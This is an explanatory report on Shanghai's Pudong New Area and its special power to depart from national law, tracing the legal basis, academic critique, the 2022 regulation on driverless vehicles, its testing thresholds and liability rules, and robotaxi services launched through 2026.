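# Shanghai's Pudong New Area as a legal testing ground for AI and driverless vehicles

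## How Pudong got the power to depart from national law

Pudong New Area is a district of Shanghai, across the Huangpu River from the old city centre. The State Council, China's cabinet, approved its development in April 1990. Chen, in *浦東開発プロジェクトに見る中央と地方の関係*, links the timing to the aftermath of the Tiananmen crackdown of June 1989. Western countries had imposed sanctions, the economy was weakening, and the leadership needed to show that market reform would continue. Shanghai had wanted the project since the mid-1980s, mainly because its infrastructure was poor and its share of the national economy was shrinking. Pudong became the first of China's "national-level new areas", of which there were 19 by 2021. Its economy is now very large for a city district. Shen and Du (2026), in *浦东引领区*, report output of 1.45 trillion yuan in the first nine months of 2026.

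Since June 2021, Shanghai's legislature has been able to pass regulations that apply only in Pudong and can, within limits, contradict national law. It has used the power for bankruptcy, food licences, imported laboratory materials and, in 2022, vehicles with no driver on board. Pudong also hosts pilots for the AI industry and for sending data abroad. In all these areas, it is hard to tell which measures needed the special power and which a ministry or a city office could have allowed anyway.

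In China, the constitution ranks above laws, which are passed by the National People's Congress (NPC) and its permanent body, the NPC Standing Committee. Below laws are the State Council's administrative regulations. Ministries issue rules, and cities such as Shanghai pass local regulations. A local regulation may not contradict a law or an administrative regulation, and the NPC Standing Committee can annul one that does. Districts cannot pass legislation and are subject to national law and their city's regulations. Until 2019, this was also true of Pudong.

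### From a city decision to the Legislation Law

Shanghai was the first to loosen the rules for Pudong. According to Shanghai Today's *Pudong given power to make laws* (2019), the standing committee of the city's congress voted on 25 July 2019 to let Pudong's own standing committee and government issue decisions and regulatory documents in five broad fields, including innovation and industrial upgrading. Pudong's standing committee could also temporarily suspend parts of Shanghai's regulations within the district if it filed the decision with the city. But the city could not let Pudong suspend national laws, because it had no power to suspend them itself.

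The power had to come from Beijing. In April 2021 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council published an opinion on Pudong's future. *浦东新区人大出台加强高水平改革开放法治保障决定 为打造社会主义现代化建设引领区注入法治动力*, from Shanghai's justice bureau, quotes the passage on law-making in full. The Shanghai legislature was to receive a power modelled on that of the special economic zones, the coastal areas such as Shenzhen where China began its market experiments. It could adapt laws, administrative regulations and ministry rules for use in Pudong. Where no law existed yet, the district could introduce its own measures.

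According to China Daily's *Draft decision on Pudong New Area laws submitted to legislature* (2021), Shanghai's government sent its request to the State Council in May, the Ministry of Justice wrote the draft, and the State Council agreed before the end of the month. District officials had meanwhile travelled to Beijing to make their case. The draft reached the NPC Standing Committee on 7 June. The next day, according to China Business Journal's *上海浦东新区或将拥有独立法规 护航“大胆试、大胆闯、自主改”*, shares in the Pudong company Lujiazui rose by the daily maximum. The committee passed the draft on 10 June.

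The NPC Standing Committee's *Decision of the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress to Authorize* (2021) grants a large power in only three clauses. The first authorises the Shanghai legislature to make Pudong regulations that fit the district's reform needs and follow the constitution and the "basic principles" of laws and administrative regulations. The second covers filing, and the third covers the starting date. The decision does not list permitted subjects or set an end date.

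Shanghai set out the procedure on 23 June 2021. Under the decision of the Standing Committee of Shanghai Municipal People's Congress (2021), the city's standing committee passes Pudong regulations and works out with Pudong's standing committee how to plan and draft them. The Shanghai Municipal People's Government (2021) undertook to put forward proposals, and the district adopted its own supporting decision on 29 July. In March 2023 the full NPC added the Pudong power to the Legislation Law, one of the country's basic laws, which governs how Chinese bodies make law. Until then the power had rested on a decision of the NPC's standing committee.

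### What an adapting provision can do

A Pudong regulation usually starts in the district. Departments and companies there report obstacles, the district keeps a running list of requests, and its officials help with the drafting. The Shanghai legislature, not the district, votes on the regulations, so the common claim that Pudong "makes its own laws" is slightly inaccurate.

The key clause in such a regulation is the adapting provision (变通规定), which departs from a law, an administrative regulation or a ministry rule. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Grants Broader Legislative Powers to Shanghai & Hainan* explains that, inside Pudong, the adapting provision prevails over the national text it contradicts. The national text still applies in neighboring districts.

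The phrase "basic principles" limits this power, but neither the national decision nor Shanghai's defines it. Chinese lawyers distinguish between a local rule that conflicts with a law directly, by breaking the wording of an article, and one that conflicts indirectly, by breaking the law's purpose or spirit. An adapting provision may conflict directly, but the "basic principles" condition seems meant to prevent indirect conflict. Whether a provision meets that condition is a matter of judgement, and the regulations offer little guidance. For example, the first article of the Shanghai Municipal People's Congress Standing Committee's *上海市浦东新区完善市场化法治化企业破产制度若干规定* (2021), on bankruptcy, invokes the basic principles of the relevant laws without specifying them.

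NPC Observer's example comes from Shenzhen, which has held a similar power since 1992. Some people in China, known as "professional fraud-fighters", make a living by knowingly buying food that breaks safety rules, complaining, and collecting the compensation. The national Food Safety Law requires agencies to investigate every complaint, but Shenzhen's regulation lets them drop a case once they find that the complainant is a professional fraud-fighter. Although the two rules conflict, Shenzhen's survived a legal challenge as a proper use of the city's power. That outcome is understandable because the regulation removes one requirement of the national law but preserves its aim. Shenzhen's agencies must still take such complaints into account when they monitor food risks.

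Shanghai does not need Beijing's advance approval for such a provision. According to the law firm DLA Piper's *China legislation breakthrough in Pudong New Area and Hainan Free Trade Port* (2021), written for clients, Shanghai can complete a departure from national law at the municipal level. It then files the regulation with the NPC Standing Committee and the State Council and explains what it has changed. The rule is already in force by then and stays in force unless the centre steps in, whereas under a prior-approval system the centre could block it simply by not responding.

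At its June 2021 session, the NPC Standing Committee also granted legislative power to the island province of Hainan, on rather different terms. The comparison below draws on NPC Observer and a 2022 article by the law professor Wang Jianxue.

| | Special economic zones | Hainan Free Trade Port | Pudong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who passes the regulations | Legislatures of Guangdong, Fujian, Hainan, Shenzhen, Xiamen, Shantou and Zhuhai | Hainan's legislature | Shanghai's legislature |
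| Subjects | Economic matters, going by the purpose of the grant | Trade, investment and related regulation | No stated limit |
| Matters that only the centre may normally regulate | Closed | Open, with central approval | Closed |
| What the filing must explain | Departures from national law | Departures and the reasons for them | Departures, including those from ministry rules |

Lin Yan, a law professor at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, told Cai (2021), in *Shanghai Gets Greater Power to Test Out Reforms*, that Pudong's regulations might well go beyond economics and trade, since the authorisation puts no area off-limits. Shenzhen had already used its power to write rules on blood donation and mental health before national laws covered them. However, some matters, such as new taxes and new crimes, are reserved for the central government. Only Hainan may legislate on these, with permission,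 so Shanghai cannot create a new crime for Pudong.

Pudong's congress and government can also issue management measures (管理措施), which rank below the regulations. These measures cannot contradict existing law. They cover matters that no law yet addresses, and the district must report them to higher authorities before they take effect. In June 2023, Pudong's standing committee adopted rules on "driverless equipment", a term that national law did not define, according to the justice bureau's *浦东新区人大出台《浦东新区促进无人驾驶装备创新应用若干规定》*. The rules gave the machines a legal identity and a right to use the road. If a measure works, the Shanghai legislature can later turn it into a regulation.

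### Twenty-four regulations, and an unknown number of departures

By July 2023 the Shanghai legislature had passed 18 Pudong regulations. The most candid official account of them is the Shanghai justice bureau's *用好中央立法授权 以高质量法治赋能高质量发展*. Officials call the regulations "small, fast and nimble", and the figures support at least "small" and "fast". All 18 had fewer than 40 articles, and 13 had fewer than 20. The quickest took two to three months, and the slowest took more than half a year.

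Most of Pudong's regulations deal with a single bottleneck. One lets a food business with a good credit record receive its licence on the spot if it signs a promise to meet the conditions. Another lets city inspectors build a case without visiting the site. By their bureau's own figures, the average time per case then fell from 27 days to under four, though part of that reduction must come from the digital system introduced with the new procedure.

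Laboratory imports are a harder case for judging what the power achieved. Biotech firms in Pudong could not import tiny amounts of foreign drugs for research, because customs required a clearance form that nobody could get for a drug not yet on sale in China. In 2021 Pudong set up a "white list" of firms and goods that could skip the form. According to Shen and Du, a Pudong regulation wrote this arrangement into law only afterwards. The regulation gave useful security to companies planning years of research, but firms on the list could already skip the form without it.

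Wang Haiyan (2026), in *高质量做好浦东新区法规立法 市人大常委会召开座谈会*, counts 24 regulations in the first five years. The legislature has since amended seven of them, and has carried out four inspections of how officials apply them. Shen and Du also count 37 management measures. The pace has slowed considerably. The justice bureau counted 18 regulations up to December 2023. Four more followed in 2024, on bonded maintenance, commercial mediation, architects' liability and electronic certificates on a blockchain, according to the Pudong New Area government's *Shanghai pioneers in local legislation to advance reform, innovation*. That seems to leave two for all of 2025 and most of 2026.

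Lawmaking for Pudong may be reviving slightly. Wang Haiyan (2026) reported in *助力上海“五个中心”建设 市人大常委会会议表决通过5件法规和决定等* that the city's standing committee passed provisions on commercial mediation in Pudong on 20 November 2026. One of the 2024 regulations already covers that subject, so this may be a replacement rather than a 25th regulation. In *市人大常委会会议昨起召开 听取法规草案审议报告等*, Wang Haiyan (2026) describes two new drafts that the same session took up, one on offshore finance and the other on products that let reinsurers pass risk on to others.

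None of these tallies separates the regulations that depart from national law from those that fill a gap in it. The justice bureau names creating new rules and adapting existing ones as the two distinctive features of Pudong regulations. The blockchain regulation, the first of its kind in the country, appears mostly to create new rules. The 24 regulations therefore can't all be counted as departures from national law, and the true number could be much lower.

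One reason may be that departures are hard to get. According to the justice bureau's account, the main difficulty in making Pudong regulations is winning support from higher departments for each point of adaptation. When a departure is large or touches a matter under central authority, Pudong first seeks the support of the city's departments, and together they then seek the backing of the ministry in Beijing. The account describes law-making as building consensus through constant negotiation. Although Shanghai formally legislates first and explains itself later, in practice much of the explaining happens beforehand, with the ministries whose rules are at stake. A ministry that objects can presumably keep a provision out of the draft without a formal veto.

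### Wang Jianxue's objection

Exempting one district from national law creates problems for the rest of the country, which Wang Jianxue, who teaches law at Tianjin University, examines in *改革型地方立法变通机制的反思与重构* (2022). Wang describes an adaptation as an authorised direct conflict with higher law, although Article 5 of the constitution commits the state to the unity of its legal system. Adaptations also threaten equality, because people on either side of a district boundary have different rights and duties, and regions without the power must compete with regions that have it. All seven grants of the power since 1981 went to the southeast coast, which was already getting richer.

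Some Chinese scholars have concluded that such powers damage the legal system so badly that the NPC should abolish them. Wang does not go that far. He argues that the unity of law should be weighed against other principles, and that the constitution also makes reform a basic state policy. He therefore borrows the proportionality test, which courts elsewhere use to judge limits on basic rights, to ask whether local departures from national law serve reform, whether milder means would work, and whether the gain justifies the damage.

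Pudong's power to depart from national law is useful for testing new rules, because nobody knows in advance whether a rule will work. A trial in one district lets the government improve or drop a rule before applying it nationwide.

Wang doubts that a new form of power was necessary. The NPC Standing Committee could have given Shanghai the same form of power as the special economic zones, but it instead created a new type of regulation named after a single place. There has also been little sign of strict central review. Wang knew of no case in which a supervising body had struck down an adapting provision, although the justice bureau's account suggests a more charitable explanation, that contentious clauses never reach the filing stage. He also warns that in the older zones, a power meant for experiments became the everyday way of legislating. Between the 2015 amendment of the Legislation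 Law and the end of 2021, Shenzhen passed 33 special-zone regulations for every ordinary one, and Zhuhai passed 20. Most of them covered subjects that an ordinary city regulation could have handled, and in some cases the city used the special power because it avoided the limits and approvals that ordinary regulations face.

The last step, weighing the gain against the damage, has to happen case by case. But Wang thinks exceptions do more damage now than in the early 1980s, when China had little national law to unify. By 2010 its leaders could declare the legal system complete, so each exception now disrupts an existing body of law.

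The argument for the power is that reform will happen anyway, and that it is better done under an authorisation, in a bounded area, with every departure declared, than by officials quietly ignoring the law. Since the 2010s, official doctrine has held that major reforms need a legal basis. Wang accepts this and sees value in local trials, but he objects to trials that never end, because a permanent experiment is hard to distinguish from a privilege. He would have Shanghai justify each departure when it files, limit it to five years as a rule, and evaluate it before it lapses. Either the NPC would then change the national law or Pudong would return to it. Two Hainan regulations from 2016 and 2017 already worked roughly like this. In the long run, he would make such trials available to every place with a legislature, as France did in 2003, though he thinks that would require a constitutional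 amendment.

A year later, the 2023 amendment brought Pudong regulations into the Legislation Law, one of the changes Wang had wanted. The justice bureau's description says the amendment added the authorisation and the filing duty, and doesn't mention a time limit. Under Wang's five-year limit, Pudong's bankruptcy regulation of November 2021 would have come up for a decision around the end of 2026. In June 2026 the national planning agency recommended 41 measures from Pudong, Shenzhen and Xiamen to the rest of the country. Those measures came from a separate programme of "comprehensive reform" pilots, so they are weak evidence that Pudong regulations are being adopted into national law.

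## The 2022 regulation on vehicles with no driver

China's Road Traffic Safety Law is written for human drivers, who need a licence, must follow the traffic rules and are fined for breaking them. Yu, Zhu and Zheng argue in *Autonomous Vehicles Regulation in Beijing* that such a system cannot accommodate cars in which software does all the driving. The national testing rules of 2021 let companies try automated vehicles on public roads, but were designed for vehicles with a driver on board who could step in. They covered tests and trial carriage but not paid services, so a company that wanted to charge for rides in driverless taxis had no national rules to rely on.

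Shanghai had already filled part of this gap. Decree 60, a city government rule in force since 15 February 2022, set out four stages for automated vehicles anywhere in Shanghai: road testing, demonstration application (trial carriage of people or goods), demonstration operation (a commercial trial) and full commercial operation. Companies could charge fares during the commercial trial. If their vehicle was liable for a crash, they had to pay the victim first and recover the money later. On 12 November 2022, eleven days before the Pudong regulation passed, three city departments issued detailed rules for commercial trials of robotaxis, buses and heavy trucks. The Pudong regulation contains the four stages, the fares and the duty to pay first, but these therefore did not originate with the special law-making power.

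Article 36 of Decree 60 requires a safety officer or driver to watch the vehicle and its surroundings at all times, and the decree did not provide for cars with no one inside. It covers only level 3 (conditional) and level 4 (high) automation under China's national standard, which runs from level 0 to level 5. Article 7 leaves Pudong's government to write measures for level 5 (full automation) under whatever authorisation it holds, and supports copying the results in other districts.

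### From self-declaration to paying passengers

The Shanghai legislature passed the regulation on 23 November 2022, and it took effect on 1 February 2023. Article 2 of the Shanghai People's Congress' *Provisions of Pudong New Area of Shanghai Municipality* (2022) defines a driverless vehicle as a connected automated vehicle with neither a driver nor a safety officer inside. The definition does not mention a level of automation, so a level 4 car falls under Decree 60 if a safety officer is on board and under the Pudong regulation if not. This was a sensible change from the decree's plan for a regulation covering only level 5, because, according to Yu and colleagues, nobody in China had yet begun testing level 5 cars.

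A company first submits a safety self-declaration, its own statement that the vehicle is safe for a given stage. This goes to Pudong's science and economy commission or, in Lingang, to that zone's administration. Officials assess the declaration with city departments, outside testing bodies and experts, and reply in writing. The process works much like a permit application, since the car may not run until the authorities confirm the declaration. The traffic police then issue a temporary number plate and an identification plate.

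The company needs a new confirmation for each of the road test, the trial carriage and the commercial trial. During road tests, the car may carry only the people and weights that the test requires. During trial carriage, it may take passengers, but the company must warn them of the risks. For a commercial trial, the company also needs an operating certificate for the vehicle, a fairly fixed area and timetable, and transport qualifications, either its own or a partner's. It may then charge fares at market rates, unless the service falls under government pricing.

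The car must be able to bring itself to a safe state when something goes wrong, and a remote monitoring system must connect it to emergency takeover persons. These employees hold a driving licence for that type of vehicle and can trigger its safety response remotely. The car sends data to the city's platform in real time. After a crash, the company must stop the car, switch on the hazard lights and call the police. Within two hours, it must upload at least 90 seconds of video from before the crash.

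The authorities suspend a car's trial after three minor traffic offences, one serious offence, or a crash for which the car bears at least equal responsibility. They end the trial after three serious offences or a single crash for which the car bears main or full responsibility. In either case, they may stop only that car or every vehicle of the same model, so even a minor collision could halt a company's trials of a whole model. A company that falsifies a declaration or refuses to fix a problem loses its right to run any trial, along with its plates and certificates.

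### Who pays after a crash

If a driverless taxi knocks down a cyclist, the traffic police assign responsibility under ordinary traffic law. They can use data from the car and the roadside equipment as evidence once they have checked it. The company must analyse the crash, with officials taking part throughout, and send its report to the police.

If the taxi's side is liable, the usual insurance rules apply and the company that owns the taxi must compensate the cyclist first. The cyclist does not have to prove that a sensor or software failed. The company can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible, such as the developer of the driving system, the car's manufacturer or an equipment supplier. But the regulation provides no method for settling disputes between these companies, so the taxi company bears the loss if it cannot prove a defect. If it wrote its own driving software,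 it cannot pass on the cost of a software fault.

For traffic offences, Article 28 directs the police to the vehicle's owner or manager, since there is no driver to fine.

The hardest part may be deciding fault. Police can establish whether a car ran a red light, but it is less clear what carelessness means for software. Yu and colleagues think the driver-centred method of assigning fault no longer fully works for driverless cars. Pudong's regulation keeps it, perhaps because basic civil rules are reserved for the central government.

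### 7,500 kilometres for one robotaxi

The regulation repeatedly refers to a "prescribed" distance without giving one. The Pudong government supplied the figures in its implementing rules, which took effect on 22 March 2023 and covered the district outside Lingang. Under these rules, a robotaxi must meet three thresholds on the roads where the company plans to run it.

| Before the car may start | It must complete | Supervised trips | Remote triggers allowed |
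|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless road tests | 1,000 km with a person in the driver's seat | No set number | 10 |
| Trial carriage | 1,500 km or 360 hours of driverless tests | At least 3 | 15 |
| A commercial trial | 5,000 km of driverless passenger trials | At least 20 | 50 |

The last column applies the same limit throughout, one remote trigger per 100 km. A car that takes the distance route must therefore cover 7,500 km with at most 75 triggers before its first paying passenger, and it must have no traffic offences and cause no accidents. Buses need 3,000 km and trucks 2,000 km before a commercial trial, instead of 5,000 km.

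The 360-hour alternative is of little use for taxis, because nearly every car will reach 1,500 km first. A car averaging 20 km/h would take 75 hours to cover that distance. To take 360 hours, it would have to average about 4.2 km/h, which is walking pace.

The car must first pass simulations and closed-course tests. Shanghai's technical test plan of February 2023 requires ten successful runs out of ten in each closed-course scenario. In some of them, testers disable part of the system while the car is moving and check that it stops safely. A car that can drive itself by day and by night must drive at least 250 of the first 1,000 km at night.

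These tests are reasonably good at detecting a car that often gets stuck or confused, but they cannot show much about serious crashes, because even ordinary drivers have those far less often than once every 7,500 km. The trigger limit is also the same in every test, so a car can advance without becoming more reliable.

Remote staff are the main protection at this stage. Each takeover person must have at least 50 hours of training and in principle watches a single vehicle, though a company can ask to change the ratio. At one person per car, removing the safety officer saves no labour, because the job just moves to an office. The company must also carry commercial insurance of at least 5 million yuan for each car or light truck and 10 million for each larger vehicle, plus at least 2 million yuan for each passenger.

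A company can apply for a batch of cars once one model has covered 20,000 km or 4,800 hours within a single stage, again with no offences, no accidents that it caused and no more than one trigger per 100 km for each car. Four robotaxis that each complete their 5,000 km of passenger trials would reach that distance. The additional cars must have the same model, driving system and operating conditions as the first ones, and a district working group decides how many cars the roads can take.

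The implementing rules expired on 31 December 2025, and the Pudong government does not appear to have published a successor. The 2022 regulation has no end date, so driverless cars still have a legal basis. But the regulation refers to prescribed distances, and the city's technical plan covers only the first 1,000 km, so the later thresholds now have no obvious source.

A replacement may come from the city instead. An undated consultation draft from Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission would allow level 4 cars to operate without a safety officer on board throughout Shanghai. Companies would start with one remote officer per car and could move to one officer for up to three cars. Some of the draft closely follows Pudong's rules, including a two-hour limit for sending staff to a car that has broken down. The draft would repeal the city's earlier testing measures but does not mention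 Pudong's. A city task force would confirm self-declarations, whereas in Pudong the district does this under a higher-ranking regulation. It is unclear how the two systems would work together.

Lu (2026), in *A Big Leap in Chinese Autonomous Driving Has Arrived, With Caveats*, reports a call for clearer rules outside Pudong. Sun Yin, who chairs the Eastern Hongqiao Group, asked Shanghai's lawmakers and political advisers for a pilot zone in Changning District. Sun wanted detailed rules for commercial self-driving vehicles and a single office for approvals.

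### Which clauses depart from national law

The regulation does not label its adapting provisions, so the reader must work out where it departs from national law.

The regulation seems to depart most clearly from existing rules in Articles 5 and 6, which allow an empty car on public roads and require the remote takeover person to hold the driving licence. It also seems to relax the transport rules. A company may run a commercial trial if it meets conditions equivalent to those for a transport operator, and the 2023 implementing rules exempt the company from the requirements on drivers.

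Yu and colleagues consider a different clause, which makes the owner or manager responsible for the car, to be a departure from national traffic law. But they also point out that national law already uses the categories of owner and manager for offences that police detect remotely. The departure is therefore fairly modest, since Pudong extended an existing idea to a new case.

On other matters the regulation leaves national control in place. Companies can test high-precision maps only with authorisation from the responsible national department, and driverless cars must obey the ordinary traffic rules. The largest restriction is in Article 16, which covers full commercial operation. It requires a vehicle to have either national product approval, which puts it in the industry ministry's catalogue, or recognition as an equivalent product. Neither the regulation nor the implementing rules specify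 who could grant that recognition. The wording on equivalent products may leave room for a local solution, but Decree 60 already contained it. National bodies also write the standards that approval depends on. Lexis China's *MIIT Seeks Comments on Intelligent and Connected Vehicle* (2026) reports that the safety standard for automated driving reached its final draft only in June 2026.

Shanghai could thus open the first three stages to driverless cars, but it could not open the fourth by itself. This limit matters less because a company can charge fares in the third stage. But a commercial trial depends on temporary plates and renewable confirmations, which makes it a weak basis for a large investment.

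It is doubtful that even the first three stages needed the special power. According to Yu and colleagues, Beijing and Wuhan also ran commercial pilots with nobody on board and staff watching remotely, and neither city has Pudong's power. Beijing based its pilots on a series of policy documents. Shanghai's new draft also suggests that the power was unnecessary, since it cites Decree 60 as its basis and relies on a remote safety officer. Article 36 of the decree does not explicitly require the officer to sit in the car, but it does require the officer to help injured people at the scene, which suggests that the drafters expected the officer to be in the car.

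The best argument for a regulation is that it is more secure than a policy document. Yu and colleagues write that officials can change policy documents easily and that companies cannot rely on them in court. A regulation is harder to change, and courts can apply it. Their research had funding from Baidu and Huawei, which have an interest in such rules, but the legal point is sound. The special power probably gave companies in Pudong a firmer right to do what other cities were allowing by administrative decision.

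### Shenzhen, Beijing and the claim to be first

Shanghai officials present the city as a pioneer. The city's working group on automated vehicles (上海市智能网联汽车测试与示范推进工作小组) lists plates for driverless testing among Shanghai's national firsts in its *上海市智能网联汽车发展报告（2025 年度）* (2026). The policy research firm Trivium China was less impressed, and in *Shanghai passes driverless vehicle regulations* (2022) it found the rules similar to those of other cities, including Beijing.

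Trivium China is right about the regulation's structure. The regulation's stages come from Decree 60, and other cities use much the same ones. For example, *厦门市智能网联汽车道路测试、示范应用、示范运营实施细则（2026年版）（征求意见稿）*, a draft from Xiamen's industry bureau (厦门市工信局), also moves from road tests to trial carriage and then to a commercial trial. Xiamen could use its special-zone power for this, but the draft is based on the national testing rules of 2021.

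Shenzhen's regulation took effect in August 2022, before Shanghai's had passed, and covers cars both with and without drivers. Yu and colleagues explain that the driver is liable if there is one, while the owner or manager is liable for a fully driverless car and can claim against the manufacturer or seller if a defect caused the crash. Shenzhen's regulation also goes further on product approval, providing for a local catalogue of approved vehicles and a temporary registration system to address the obstacle that Pudong's Article 16 leaves in place. However, Yu and colleagues report that the city was still exploring how to set up the catalogue.

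Beijing's regulation, in force since April 2025, is an ordinary local regulation because the capital has no power to depart from national law. The June 2024 draft that Yu and colleagues discuss had almost the same liability rule as Pudong's. If the car is at fault while the driving system is on, the owner or manager pays and can then claim against the manufacturer, the seller or another responsible party. The draft left the main vehicle standards to future national rules. If an ordinary regulation can make the owner or manager pay first, Pudong did not need special authority for its liability rule.

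Pudong's regulation deals only with vehicles that have nobody inside, whereas Shenzhen's treats them as one category among several. The two regulations differ more in focus than in legal reach. Yu and colleagues consider the differences between the two cities' liability rules harmful to a uniform legal system.

### Delivery and cleaning robots

Article 33 covers smaller machines, such as delivery and street-cleaning robots. On the road, they follow the rules for non-motor vehicles, such as bicycles. The article leaves the details to Pudong and Lingang, under the guidance of city departments. Pudong's congress set out those details in its management measures on "driverless equipment", which took effect on 1 September 2023.

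The Shanghai justice bureau has explained the choices behind the 20 articles. The police wanted the definition to cover only low-speed wheeled equipment, so that nobody would confuse the robots with driverless cars. Each machine carries an identification plate, which serves the same purpose as a car's temporary number plate. It must keep to a dedicated lane or the bicycle lane, and the measures limit when it may leave the lane to overtake or stop. The drafters consulted several robot operators, including the online retailer JD and the delivery-vehicle maker Neolix.

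The bureau calls the measures China's first attempt to regulate such equipment through a legal document. The qualifier "legal document" matters because Beijing had already given delivery vehicles a right to use the road under its policy pilot zone, set up in 2021. The classification was probably more valuable to the companies. A motor vehicle has to pass strict tests and obtain product approval, while a non-motor vehicle has to meet national limits on speed, weight and size. A small delivery robot can meet those limits much more easily than a robotaxi can obtain national approval.

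## Driverless vehicles on Pudong's roads, 2023–2026

After the Pudong regulation took effect in February 2023, companies started driverless road tests that summer, offered free rides from the summer of 2024, and began charging fares in August 2025. According to the dates in China Daily's *Shanghai 'model' sets pace for robotaxi services* (2025), Beijing, Guangzhou and Shenzhen had already approved commercial rides without drivers by then, which made Shanghai the last of the four cities to allow them, even though it had a special law for driverless cars.

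### Road tests and free rides

Pudong opened 29.3 km of public roads for testing driverless vehicles in 2022 and another 205 km in March 2024 (Tang 2024, *Shanghai’s Latest Test Zone for Driverless Cars Includes World’s First 5G-A Pilot*). Much of the early testing took place in Jinqiao, an industrial area of Pudong. By May 2023, four companies were testing taxis, delivery vehicles, shuttle buses and automatic parking there (Lin 2023, *Legal support drives unmanned vehicles in Shanghai*).

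Lingang issued driverless test permits before Pudong's own government did. On 8 June 2023 it licensed 15 vehicles from four companies, according to *UTOPILOT, TuSimple, SAIC AI Lab, Pegasus granted first batch driverless road test* (Gabriella, 2023). SAIC is Shanghai's state-owned carmaker, and Utopilot and TuSimple develop self-driving trucks. Pudong followed on 8 July with permits for another 15 vehicles. *Pudong District of Shanghai issues first licenses for on-road testing of unmanned* (MarkLines, 2023) names the recipients as Baidu, AutoX and Pony.ai. Baidu is a search company that also runs the robotaxi service Apollo Go, while AutoX and Pony.ai specialise in self-driving cars.

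These permits were for road tests, which do not allow passengers. But in the Pudong government's *Driverless robotaxi services launched in Shanghai's Pudong district* (2023), officials described them as a step into commercial service and credited the special law-making power.

Companies could not carry the public in driverless vehicles until 4 July 2024, when SAIC, Baidu, AutoX and Pony.ai received permits for demonstration application, the trial carriage stage. The permits lasted six months, according to the Shanghai government's *Four companies secure license for driverless vehicles at WAIC* (2024). Lin-gang Special Area's *Shanghai plans to launch driverless taxis for public use in Aug* describes a small batch of 20 robotaxis, on routes connecting Jinqiao and Lingang.

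AutoX had five of the 20 vehicles. Each had driven at least 1,500 km before the company got its permit, and at least one would have to complete 5,000 km of free passenger trials before AutoX could charge passengers, according to the Shanghai government's *Shanghai issues first license plates for driverless vehicles* (2024). Pudong's implementing rules set the same distances, so officials seem to have followed them.

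Paid rides began a year later. The central government may have caused part of the delay. In 2024 residents of Wuhan, a city in central China, protested that Apollo Go would take taxi drivers' jobs, and regulators froze approvals for several months late that year. *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, dates the end of the freeze to early 2025.

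### Paid rides and the people still on board

On 26 July 2025, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, city departments issued permits for demonstration operation, the commercial trial. Monika (2025) reported in *Shanghai accelerates L4 autonomous driving push with new pilot operation licenses issued* that the permits went to eight companies in five consortia and covered four vehicle models, for taxis and freight. The recipients China Daily names do not include AutoX, whose vice-president had told Lin two years earlier that legislation was "essential" for driverless cars.

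These permits were new in allowing an empty driver's seat, and Xinmin (2025) gives their category as 主驾无人, "driver's seat empty". City publications often call them Shanghai's first permits of the kind, but Baidu and the taxi company Dazhong had received one in April 2023 for Jiading, in the city's north-west, where safety drivers rode in the cars. A year after the Xinmin report, 陈 (2026), in *直击WAIC｜享道出行启动上汽Robotaxi量产定制车项目*, described SAIC's permit as one of the city's first "based on the regulation" (基于法规). That description is probably the most direct link between the Pudong regulation and a paid service.

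Four passenger services opened within three weeks. The table combines China Daily's account with the Shanghai government's *Shanghai rolls out commercial robotaxi service* (2025) and *Driverless robotaxi now connects Disney Resort and Pudong airport* (2025), and the Lin-gang Special Area's *First group of robotaxis in Lin-gang begin commercial operations* (2025).

| Service | Start in 2025 | Area | Fare | Staff in the car |
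|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai with Jin Jiang | 1 August | Jinqiao and Huamu, weekdays | 14 yuan for the first 3 km, then 2.7 yuan per km up to 15 km | Driver's seat empty |
| SAIC AI Lab with Qiangsheng | 15 August | Lingang, 58 stops | 16 yuan for up to 5 km, then 4 yuan per km | Not reported |
| Baidu with Dazhong | 15 August | Jinqiao, about 25 sq km and 70 stops, weekdays | Not reported | No safety operator in the car |
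| SAIC and its car brand IM Motors | 20 August | Disney resort to Pudong airport | Free | Safety operator in the driver's seat |

The press and the city called all of these services driverless, but the resort-to-airport line had a person behind the wheel because part of the route runs on highways. It therefore falls outside even the looser category of "driver's seat empty". The line, which charged no fares, was a useful trial of automated driving at higher speeds.

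The paid services are harder to classify. Zhu and Yang (2025) called the August cars "fully driverless" in *14 yuan to start a ride! Shanghai rolls out fully driverless taxis*, but according to the Shanghai government's account of the same launch, some still carried safety staff in the passenger seat. Cars with safety staff aboard would seem to fall under Decree 60, the ordinary city rule, and so would not need the special power. Baidu's five cars in Jinqiao most clearly meet the regulation's definition, since Dazhong's marketing manager said they ran without in-vehicle safety operators.

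It is not clear how much this has changed since. In August 2026 Pan Shaoying of IT Times, a Shanghai technology newspaper, still described the Jinqiao taxis as having an empty driver's seat. By contrast, *Pony.ai Wins Approval to Test Its Gen-7 Robotaxis in Changsha* (Faisal, 2026) lists Shanghai among the cities where Pony.ai runs fully driverless commercial services.

The permits also required each technology company to work with an established taxi operator, which cleans and charges the cars and deals with incidents on the road. China Daily describes this requirement as unique to Shanghai. The 2022 regulation lets a company use either its own transport qualifications or a partner's, so the compulsory partnership looks like an administrative choice. It gives the taxi companies a share in a business that could otherwise replace them, which may be part of its purpose.

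TechNode's *China greenlights autonomous ride hailing service in all first tier cities* (2025) reported that these services were permitted in a 759-square-kilometre zone in Pudong, about 30 times the area that Baidu's service covered at its launch.

### What the official totals count

Shanghai publishes mostly citywide figures. According to the city's working group, by the end of 2025 Shanghai had opened 3,173 roads totaling 5,238.82 km for automated driving tests, covering about a third of its area. It had licensed 932 vehicles from 41 companies, and these vehicles had driven more than 34.55 million km. Of these, 192 from 13 consortia had permits for demonstration operation and had completed about 556,000 orders.

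The 932 licences must be a cumulative total, as the working group's Chinese text reports, because Tang had already counted 794 vehicles from 32 companies in March 2024. The Shanghai government's *Shanghai strengthens intelligent connected vehicle development* (2026) instead presents them as all issued in 2025. Shanghai added only 138 vehicles in the roughly 21 months after Tang's count, while its test roads more than doubled in length.

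The working group does not separate the 556,000 orders by district or by whether anyone from the company was on board, so they do not measure driverless travel in Pudong. Cars with safety drivers, which had been running under demonstration permits in Jiading since 2023, probably account for a good part of the total.

The group reports that nearly all roads in Pudong were open for testing. The main exception is the financial district, Lujiazui, which city official Han Dadong ruled out because of its heavy traffic, according to the Pudong government's *Shanghai to expand autonomous driving areas in Pudong New Area* (2025). Each robotaxi service still needs its own approved area, so people can't necessarily hail one on a road that is open for testing. Pudong also had 132 delivery, cleaning and similar machines from seven companies operating under the district's 2023 rules on driverless equipment.

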